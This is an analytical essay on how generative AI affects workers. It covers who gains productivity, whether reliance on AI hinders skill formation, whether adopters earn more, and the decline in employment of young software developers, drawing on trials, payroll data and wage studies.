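In *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" and warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence". If a junior's AI-assisted drafts look like a senior's, she and her boss may both believe she has a senior's skill, until a draft contains a mistake that neither she nor the AI can detect.

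This trial is weak evidence for that idea. As Park notes, only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and 7 of them were in the group without AI. By a rough calculation, comparing 17 people with 7 gives a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the juniors could have improved as much as the seniors did without the trial detecting it. The same calculation for the 67 seniors gives a standard error of about 0.26, so the difference between juniors and seniors could easily be chance. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, and a trial of that size could have measured the difference much more precisely. The juniors also didn't get worse on average, so the trial doesn't show that AI eroded anyone's skill.

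### What decides who gains

A worker who gets an answer from AI saves time if the answer is right, or if she notices that it's wrong. Suppose a programmer always tries AI first. Her expected time for a task, including any repairs that her mistakes cause later, is

$$T = c + (1-p)\,\bigl(q\,t + (1-q)\,r\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the time she spends prompting the AI and reading its answer, and $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. If it's wrong, she notices with probability $q$ and does the task by hand, which takes $t$ hours. If she doesn't notice, somebody later spends $r$ hours repairing the damage.

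Suppose that prompting the AI and reading its answer takes half an hour, and that missing a mistake adds 20 hours of work. An expert needs 2 hours to do the task by hand and spots 90% of wrong answers, while a novice needs 5 hours and spots 30%.

| | By hand | With AI that is right 95% of the time | With AI that is right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 5 hours | 1.3 hours | 5.2 hours |
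| Expert | 2 hours | 0.7 hours | 1.6 hours |

When AI is right 95% of the time, the novice saves about 75% of her time and the expert about 65%, and the gap between their times shrinks from 3 hours to about 36 minutes. When AI is right 70% of the time, the expert still saves 18%, but the novice would do slightly better without it.

The novice may not realise this, especially if her colleagues do the repairs. In the last column she herself spends less than an hour on each task, so she seems to be working five times as fast as before. A manager who counted only her finished tasks would get the same impression. This is one way Autor's illusion of competence could arise even if nobody were careless.

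AI also helps most when it does the step a worker finds hardest. This fits the model by Agrawal and colleagues, in which AI replaces the skill of carrying out a task, so workers who lack only that skill should gain a lot. The table applies this to the studies so far.

| Study | What AI supplied | What people still had to do | Who gained more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Replies like those of good agents | Choose a reply that fits the customer | Novices |
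| Cruces and colleagues | Analysis and writing | Check the answer against a short report | The less educated |
| Autor and colleagues, drafts with AI | Wording for a patent | Check that it covers the invention | Juniors |
| Roldán-Monés | Material for a debate | Use it against a live opponent | High-ability students |
| Otis and colleagues | Business advice | Pick out the good advice and act on it | Stronger owners |
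| Daniotti and colleagues | Code | Spot mistakes and fit the code into a project | Seniors |

Customer support suits novices using AI particularly well because the same problems keep coming back. Customers also complain soon if the advice doesn't work, so even a new agent can tell when a suggestion was wrong. A shopkeeper who follows bad pricing advice may not discover the mistake for months.

The complexity of a task matters mainly because it affects how often AI gets the task right and how hard its mistakes are to see. Juniors can gain more from AI even when the task is complex, as they did in drafting patents, which takes years to learn.

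Programmers fit this account least well, since juniors gained more in the autocomplete trials and seniors gained more on GitHub, with similar tools. Employers may explain the difference. A company usually gives a junior small, well-defined tasks and has a senior check her work, so the senior supplies the judgement that the junior lacks. A beginner on a public project often has to choose what to work on and may get little help. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a count of the junior's pull requests wouldn't include the extra time the senior spends checking them.

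The account does fit METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down most on the tasks they knew best. If an expert can fix something in 20 minutes, it isn't worth spending half an hour prompting the AI and checking its output.

It's easy to make an explanation fit known results, so the trial by Bennett and colleagues at an Indian IT company could be a fairer test of this account. If the account is right, AI should help juniors more than seniors on the precisely specified tasks, and this difference should be smaller or absent on the tasks based on interviews.

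Better AI should help novices catch up with experts on any given task, because novices gain most as its answers become more reliable. This may already have happened for some of the work in Daniotti and colleagues' data, which end in 2024. But people also use better AI for harder work, so a novice who had to judge four lines from an autocomplete tool in 2023 may now have to judge an agent's changes to twenty files.

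### Whether people learn less when AI helps

Workers normally learn to spot AI's mistakes by making and fixing their own for years, and juniors who hand their work to AI may get less of that practice. Shen and Tamkin tested this in January 2026, in Anthropic's trial *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just worked with.

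The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. It finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs for checking AI's work. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, students also understood less of their own code after building it with an agent.

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants solved a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that would give them the answers if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without losing pay.

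| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by the control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could qualify by copying the AI's answers. More of them therefore stayed in the AI group, which lowered its score on the final problems. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the difference fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

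Six points is still a notable effect after about 15 minutes, but it may reflect motivation more than ability. The participants had just lost a tool that gave them the answers, and they were doing sums for a fixed payment of a few dollars, so some of them probably didn't make the effort. A programmer whose AI tool breaks down an hour before a deadline has more reason to keep trying.

Other experiments found that people did at least as well without AI after practising with it. Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away after the email task and asked participants about the cause of the business problem. Less educated participants who had used AI did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, though they still trailed the better educated. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI wrote better a day later without it. The customer-support agents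 who had used AI also seem to have learned from it, since they still worked faster during outages than they had before they got the tool.

#### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

People generally retained more when they used AI to understand something than when they used it to get an answer. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the AI to explain ideas scored well on the quiz, while those who had it do the work scored badly.

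Liu and colleagues found the same in their second experiment. About 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%.

These people chose how to use AI, so the comparison may partly reflect existing differences between them. Participants who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. So they were probably keener or more skilled than average, even though a short test beforehand had found no significant difference between the groups. People who ask for hints may be keener too.

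A trial that randomly assigns different kinds of AI avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues, in which secondary-school students practised maths with either an ordinary chatbot or a version designed to tutor them. The ordinary chatbot made students do worse when they later worked on their own, while the tutoring version did less harm. So the design of the tool seems to matter, as well as the character of the person using it.

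Effort also matters. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people who relied heavily on AI wrote good emails whether or not they put in much effort. But when participants had to answer questions without AI, only those who had both used it heavily and kept working on the task themselves did much better than the rest.

In a randomised experiment with students writing essays, Reyes and colleagues found that the learning gains from AI lasted at least a week. Students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. Those who had AI explain concepts improved most in their later unaided writing, while those who had it generate text lost their gains as soon as they had to write without it.

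It may also matter when in a task people use AI. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses his trial with law students. Those who used AI early in a task did better later without it, which surprised the researchers. Schwarcz was more worried about using AI to revise legal analysis.

A junior programmer could apply this by asking AI why a page loads slowly, fixing the page herself and then asking what she missed. This would take longer than having an agent fix it, and an employer who counts pull requests may not be willing to pay for the extra time.

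### How far short experiments can speak to careers

Most of these experiments lasted less than a day and the longest ran for three months, while a programmer may work for forty years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. It could build up with daily use, or disappear as people learn which tasks to do themselves. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that even the patent trial was too short to show what happens over a career.

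Observing people for longer creates other problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored far higher on assignments that allowed AI than in supervised exams without it. This gap could have appeared without AI, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so it doesn't establish that the students learned little.

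Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers, who practise online but compete in contests that ban AI. He searched their practice records for signs of AI help, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among newer programmers who reached a major university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards these signs tended to do better without AI.

This doesn't mean that AI made the average programmer better, because people have to qualify for the contest, and those who let AI replace their practice may have failed to. Those who qualified could be mostly people who used AI to learn, which is how Yao interprets the result. An employer could make the same mistake in ten years if it sees that its senior engineers all learned with AI and are very good, but overlooks everyone who never became senior.

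How much a failure to learn would harm a worker depends on how reliable AI becomes. Suppose the novice in the example above relies on AI so much that she never becomes an expert. If AI is right 70% of the time, each task takes her about 3.5 hours longer than it would have taken her as an expert. The difference falls to about 36 minutes if AI is right 95% of the time, and to about 7 minutes at 99%. People rightly stopped worrying about long division once calculators became reliable. But failing to learn would still do a lot of harm wherever one missed mistake can cause serious damage, for example in software that controls a medical device.

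Nearly all of this research also assumes that the novice has a job. The economist Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, warns that the experiments mostly measure how AI helps workers, and give less evidence about whether it replaces them. An experiment would count a new customer-support agent who becomes a third more productive as having gained from AI. But if her employer later has AI answer the easy questions by itself, the next novice may never be hired, and would get neither the higher output nor the practice. Finding out whether this is happening to young programmers requires employment records.

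## Whether adopters earn more because of AI

In 1989, Americans who used a computer at work earned 38% more per hour than those who didn't. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, tried to find out how much of that gap came from the computers. He used a government survey to compare workers who were alike in more and more respects.

| What the comparison held constant | Computer users' extra pay, 1989 |
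| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits | 20.6% |
| Those traits and 8 broad occupations | 17.6% |
| Those traits and 44 narrower occupations | 13.9% |
| Those traits, 44 occupations and 48 industries | 11.4% |

The gap shrank at every step but never disappeared, and Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10–15%. He had a reasonable argument that selection didn't explain the gap. Employers would probably give computers to their best workers first, so the gap should have narrowed as ordinary workers got them too. But between 1984 and 1989, the share of workers using computers rose from 25% to 37%, and the gap grew slightly.

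DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a very similar gap in three large German surveys. But the surveys also covered other tools, and workers who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils earned much more as well. So did people who sat down to work. Employers don't give people raises for using a pencil. Pencil users must have earned more because of the kind of people they were or the kind of jobs they had, and the same could be true of computer users. In general,

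$$\text{measured pay gap} = \text{effect of the tool} + \text{gap there would have been without it}$$

Computers may still have raised pay. But comparing users with non-users at a single moment doesn't separate the effect of computers from the effect of other differences between the workers. Controlling for more traits doesn't fully solve this, because no survey records everything employers pay for. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, notes that research on how computers affect wages more or less stopped after the pencil result.

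### The premium for AI skills

Many claims about AI and pay have the same weakness, including the widely quoted figure that workers with AI skills earn 62% more, up from 57% a year earlier. The figure comes from the accounting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which analysed over a billion job advertisements. PwC describes the premium as the difference in pay between, for example, two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

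Within each sector, PwC compared the average pay in job advertisements that asked for at least one AI skill with the average in all the others. It acknowledges that it didn't control for education, experience or location. In consumer markets the premium was 118%, which would make sense if the calculation compared a supermarket chain's machine-learning engineers with its cashiers. The premium therefore doesn't measure how much more a cashier would earn if she learned to use a chatbot.

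The premium is much smaller when the jobs are more alike. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses online career profiles to compare Americans who started work in the same occupation, company, city and year. Those who listed a generative AI skill had starting salaries about 8–9% higher. Even this gap may be partly selection, since ambitious people may be more likely to list such skills. The salaries are also estimated partly from job title and seniority, so people who list AI skills may simply have got more senior positions.

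### What Danish pay records show

Researchers can avoid the pencil problem if they know what adopters earned before using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an update of their earlier Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked their late-2024 survey to monthly tax records of earnings and hours. The survey covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers.

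Among workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, those who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already had these advantages before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A study that began in 2024 could easily have credited the 9% premium to AI.

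Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the difference-in-differences method to measure whether the gap had changed since November 2022. Their estimates of the change in earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and they ruled out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

The researchers also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, had started in the first year, or said they saved more than an hour a day. This matters because many adopters hardly use AI, and including them could hide a large effect on the rest. An hour is about an eighth of a normal working day, so if even a modest share of that saving had gone into pay, the raise would have been noticeable. Workers' own answers matched the records, with 97.7% of adopters saying that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

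Rigid pay scales can't fully explain this result either. Collective agreements set Danish teachers' pay, but software developers mostly negotiate their own, and neither group showed a significant effect on earnings. The estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall one, so a small gain for developers could have gone undetected.

The method can't detect a change that affects adopters and non-adopters equally. If AI had lowered everyone's pay by 5%, the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. Humlum and Vestergaard think such a change is unlikely, because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all Danish earnings, and 99.5% of non-adopters reported no effect on their own pay.

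#### Moves into better-paid occupations

Adopters did change occupation more often. By December 2024, they had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, compared with non-adopters. The difference was clearest among IT support staff, and to some extent office clerks, whose jobs don't require formal qualifications. There was no difference among teachers and accountants, who need years of training that a chatbot can't replace.

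Adopters who switched occupations tended to move into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is the study's most hopeful result for people who think AI helps those who adopt it. For example, someone who knows a little about computers might be able to do a support job she couldn't have done before, because she can use a chatbot to look up what she doesn't know.

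But the 12 points don't measure AI's effect on their earnings. People often change jobs because they have found better pay, and the comparison group was everyone else in work, not just non-adopters who had also switched. Changing jobs could also lead people to use AI, since somebody new to a job has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Adopters weren't switching jobs more often than others before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that they were simply people who change jobs a lot. Even if AI had caused all the extra moves, and each had brought a 12-point gain, the average adopter's earnings would have risen by only about 0.5%, which is well within the range that the study can't rule out.

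The study is good evidence that two years of chatbots did little for adopters' pay. But its records end in December 2024, just before interactive coding agents spread, so it can't show whether a programmer who now directs several agents earns more because of it. Pay may also respond slowly, since most workers in these occupations negotiate once a year and had only about two chances to ask for a share of any gain.

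### Pay in exposed American occupations

American studies cover a later period but mostly lack data on who uses AI, so they compare occupations by their exposure to it. In industries such as finance, information and professional services, Azar and colleagues compared occupations near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). In official data on 431 occupations, pay in both groups followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release. By 2025, median pay in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, after inflation, with no detectable change in employment.

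Starting pay should react sooner, because employers can offer less to a new recruit more easily than they can cut an employee's salary. In the career-profile data, which run to June 2026, starting pay in the more exposed jobs fell by 10.8% relative to the less exposed ones. The fall was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, while the effect on senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Starting pay fell at least as much for juniors over 40 as for younger ones.

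To rule out other causes, the researchers accounted for how well each occupation suited remote work. The fall remained even when they compared jobs within the same detailed occupation, using small differences in their tasks. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the official data, removing the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable shrinks the average fall from about 4.6% to 1.3%. The official figure was also larger in 2024, at 6.7%, than in 2025, when many more people were using AI, which doesn't fit well with AI being the cause.

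#### Why pay could fall without layoffs

Azar and colleagues suggest that exposed workers have fewer other jobs to go to. The rate at which workers moved directly from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points in the more exposed jobs, more than a quarter of its earlier level. A programmer with a rival offer can ask her boss to match it, but if nobody else is hiring, she has to accept a small raise or none.

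Workers also became less sensitive to pay. Before ChatGPT, an employer in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI could expect about 5% fewer people to leave if it paid 1% more. Afterwards, it could expect only about 3% fewer. Employers can therefore hold down pay with less risk of losing staff. AI might have caused this by reducing demand for exposed work, but the study can't establish why workers' options got worse.

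These findings are consistent with the 8–9% premium for people who list AI skills. Azar and colleagues found that when the share of a company's workers with such skills in a given occupation and city was 10 percentage points higher, starting pay there was about 1.5% lower. If that pattern held up to a share of 50%, people without AI skills would earn about 7% less than if nobody had those skills. People with AI skills would earn 8–9% more than that, or roughly what everyone would have earned if nobody had AI skills. They would be like the freelancers who had to adopt AI just to keep their old income. However, the researchers treat the correlation as descriptive, because low pay might lead people to learn AI skills.

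#### Other American estimates

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) called an occupation highly exposed if people used Claude for at least half its tasks, weighted by importance. After 2023, real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in others, again with no detectable effect on employment.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations behind that estimate met the threshold, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, so anything unusual in two or three of them could move the result. The slowdown was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7 points, and wasn't statistically significant in the best-paid quarter, where most programmers would be. Similarly, Lisa Simon, chief economist of the data company Revelio Labs, told WorldatWork, an association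 for pay specialists, that pay had grown more slowly in low-paid occupations that used more AI, but that the link was weak in high-paid ones.

Advertised pay, however, seems to have risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports a study by the job site Indeed in which advertised pay rose by 46% in those occupations between the start of 2021 and September 2026, compared with 25% in the least exposed, such as nursing and cleaning.

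Part of this comes from employers seeking more senior workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the entry-level share of advertisements fell from 29% to 10%, and the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. If pay stayed at $80,000 for junior jobs, $110,000 for mid-level jobs and $150,000 for senior jobs, that shift alone would raise average advertised pay from about $110,000 to $126,000, or 14%. The job site Indeed estimated that exposed jobs had gained a pay premium of 5.7% since ChatGPT's release, which fell to 2.4% after accounting for seniority.

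A small premium remains. Azar and colleagues found a fall instead, perhaps because they used a different comparison group. They compared jobs within the same companies or industries, while Indeed's least exposed group included jobs from across the economy. Suppose a bank raises its programmers' pay by 10% and its security guards' by 15%, while restaurants raise their cooks' pay by 5%. The programmers have lost ground within the bank, but their raise is above the average for guards and cooks combined if cooks outnumber guards. Azar and colleagues' method is better at removing other influences on pay, such as a boom in one industry, so it deserves more weight as evidence of AI's effect. But neither study recorded who adopted AI, so both findings could be true even if adopters gained and their colleagues lost.

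### Programmers' pay

*The data does not show mass unemployment*, by the computer scientist Lemire (2026), reports that American software developers earn about $148,000 a year on average, slightly more than before, and that the best-paid tenth earn more than they did in 2021. As with the job advertisements, though, an average can rise because a company employs fewer juniors. These figures also don't show what developers would have earned without AI.

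Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell most in the information industry, which includes software publishers. The fall there was about 40% larger than across all the industries they studied. But the information industry also employs journalists and film editors, and many programmers work for banks or manufacturers.

*稳就业｜AI时代，程序员转型进行时* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin, reports that software and algorithm jobs in newer technical fields in China pay an average of 456,000 yuan a year, 1.6 times as much as traditional programming jobs. Using AI may not explain this gap, because an experienced algorithm specialist may have earned far more than an ordinary web developer before either of them used it.

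None of these sources follows individual programmers' pay before and after they adopted coding agents. That would require something like the Danish records for 2025 and 2026, preferably with the date each programmer started using an agent.

### Where the gain can go instead

If AI makes adopters more productive but their pay doesn't rise, the benefit may be going to someone else or reaching the worker in another form. Suppose a programmer earns $120,000 and her company sells her work for $200,000. AI lets her do 10% more, worth $20,000 at the old prices. The company might spend $3,000 of that on AI tools, cut customers' prices by $9,000 and keep $6,000 as profit. That leaves $2,000 for her, a 1.7% raise. The Danish study would have had trouble detecting a raise that small even if every adopter had received it.

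Instead of earning more, a worker who adopts AI could work less hard for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people might accept unchanged wages if AI makes their jobs easier or more interesting, as some of the programmers in METR's trials said it did. But about 85% of Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

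Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI's output or complying with rules about its use, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Teachers, for example, now look for homework that AI wrote, which takes time but doesn't bring in money the school could use to pay them more. Workers may also overestimate how much time AI saves, as METR's developers did, in which case there is less gain to share.

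Edlich and Slok believe that companies are keeping the gains by holding down pay, but they didn't measure profits in the occupations they studied. Lichtenberg cites an analysis by Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen, which found that profits at American non-financial companies reached 15.2% of the value they added in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest share since the Second World War. Gapen attributes the rise to companies raising prices while their costs per unit barely changed, rather than to AI making them more productive. Customers weren't getting lower prices overall, although software may have become cheaper.

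PwC finds that staff costs per employee rose by 24% between 2018 and 2025 at the companies most exposed to AI, compared with 17% at the least exposed. It takes this as a sign that the most exposed companies share their gains with workers. But it assigned exposure by industry, so it was largely comparing different kinds of businesses, such as insurers with mines, and it left out companies that had closed.

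### The falling share of income paid to employees

Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of American gross domestic income, the total that workers and businesses earn from production. That share has been declining since the 1970s, long before generative AI. Workers can get raises while the share falls, as in the example of the ten programmers.

A further fall could mean that AI is moving income from workers to owners, but it could also have other causes. Companies that raise prices without raising pay increase the profit share whether or not they use AI, and Gapen's analysis suggests that many did this. Lichtenberg also cites David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who says that workers find it unusually hard to move to better-paid jobs because companies are hiring so little, and that fewer than 7% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

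The measured effects of AI on pay are also too small to lower labour's share of income much. Edlich and Slok estimate that slower pay growth costs workers in highly exposed occupations about $28 billion a year. The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year, so even if AI caused that entire loss and all of it went to profits, labour's share would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They consider their estimate a lower bound because it covers only 3.7% of the workforce, but the loss would have to be more than ten times as large to lower labour's share by one percentage point.

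## What has happened to programmers' jobs

American companies employ more software developers than they did when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but fewer developers aged 22 to 25. The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026, all at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021.

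The researchers divided occupations into fifths by their exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, while cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed.

Researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment grew even in the occupations most exposed to AI, though a little more slowly than elsewhere. Only the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell far behind.

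| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

### What the 19% means

The study's best-known result is that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

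For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have had 110, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 0.19$$

The 19% shortfall is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them. If the less exposed occupations hadn't grown, the same fall in exposed jobs would have produced a figure of 11%. About two-fifths of the shortfall therefore depends on growth in other jobs, such as nursing and home care, which may have grown because the population is ageing.

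Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each company. By the current measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

### Software developers by age

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research centre that Brynjolfsson directs, publishes monthly charts from the same payroll records. In July 2026 they showed large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines among the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

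The blog post *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* estimates from a chart in the November 2025 version of the study that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 19% from its peak in late 2022. Employment had grown in every age group over 30, and was up about 14% among developers aged 41 to 49. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology writer, similarly reports a fall of nearly 20% among the youngest by July 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a fall of that size since 2024, which doesn't match the other accounts.

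Young developers' employment fell by 19%, which matches the study's overall shortfall only by coincidence. The developers' figure is a fall from their own peak, with no comparison group. Measured against less exposed workers of the same age, their shortfall would be larger.

Young developers make up only about 8% of all developers, according to the blog post, so a 19% fall in their number lowers the total by about 1.5%. Growth among older developers more than offset this, so total developer employment in the payroll data still rose by about 4.4%. The total alone therefore doesn't reveal the fall among young developers.

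Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT came out, although the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have hired fewer of the lower-paid juniors, which would increase the average even if nobody's pay rose.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A company can end up with fewer young workers because it hires fewer or because more of them leave. To tell these apart, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a company's payroll included someone who hadn't been on it the month before, and a departure whenever someone disappeared from it.

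Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, the employment gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI came from hiring, which fell further in the highly exposed jobs. Departures can't explain the gap, because they fell at least as much in the highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Reduced hiring also helps to explain why older workers have been largely unaffected so far. Suppose a company hires 25 graduates a year, all aged 22, and nobody leaves. It has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts its intake to 20 a year, four years later it will have 80 in that age group, without having dismissed anyone. It will still have 100 programmers aged 26 to 29, because it hired all of them before the cut.

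If companies keep hiring fewer juniors and don't recruit more experienced people instead, the shortfall will gradually move up through the age groups. The modest declines among developers in their late twenties could be an early sign of this. So steady employment among people over 30 is weaker evidence that experience protects workers than it first appears.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young workers most, even without AI, because people just starting out need to be hired. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

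### Whether AI automates or augments the work

The declines among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to augment their work.

The classification comes from Anthropic, which had Claude label samples of its own conversations. A conversation counted as automation if the user simply handed over a task, such as formatting a document, or kept reporting errors for Claude to fix. It counted as augmentation if the user and Claude worked together, for example to refine a draft. Claude could also choose neither label. Anthropic then matched the conversations to the tasks that make up each occupation.

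Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how much people used Claude for them and by the shares of that use that were automation and augmentation. In occupations where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The augmentation measure had no clear link with young workers' employment, but in occupations where it was one standard deviation higher, growth was about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

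The link with automation also appears in more recent Claude data, and it's harder to explain by factors like interest rates, which have no obvious connection to how people use a chatbot. But the labels are crude, because they count it as automation even when a programmer does part of the work by running Claude's code, finding an error and reporting it back. The user might also be a student or a hobbyist rather than someone in the occupation.

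The evidence that augmentation protects jobs is weaker. Registered nurses and general maintenance workers are among the occupations with the highest augmentation shares in the original data. Hospitals' need for nurses has little to do with chatbots, so growth in these occupations doesn't show that augmentation caused it.

### Other explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and many people had started working from home. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, and how it changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for some of these other possible explanations.

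| What the comparison accounts for | Companies in the data since 2018 | Companies in the data since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

#### Interest rates and taxes

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. Rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect on software companies that had relied on cheap money from investors.

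The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once they account for changes at each company. Other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* blames coding agents for the worst of the decline, in 2024 and early 2025, but agents began to spread only in early 2025.

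A 2022 change in American tax law also stopped companies deducting the full cost of software development straight away, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is nearly the same when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology companies.

This defends the general finding well, but it doesn't settle what happened to programmers. Even if AI reduced hiring of young accountants, taxes and interest rates could still explain much of the fall among young developers. The February reply describes that fall as "a consequence of various factors".

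#### Trends from before ChatGPT

The occupations most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people could do many of those jobs from home. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in them rose about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed the earlier rise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this reversal was complete by November 2022. If the end of the boom fully explained the decline, employment should have stopped falling then, but it fell another 17 points. A temporary pandemic effect is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the later decline, but this doesn't rule out a longer-lasting change, such as remote work or disrupted schooling.

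#### Education

The most serious challenge to the AI explanation is that accounting for education cuts the gap by half or more. In occupations where over 70% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, with little difference between the more and less exposed jobs. The cause may be something that affected young graduates in general.

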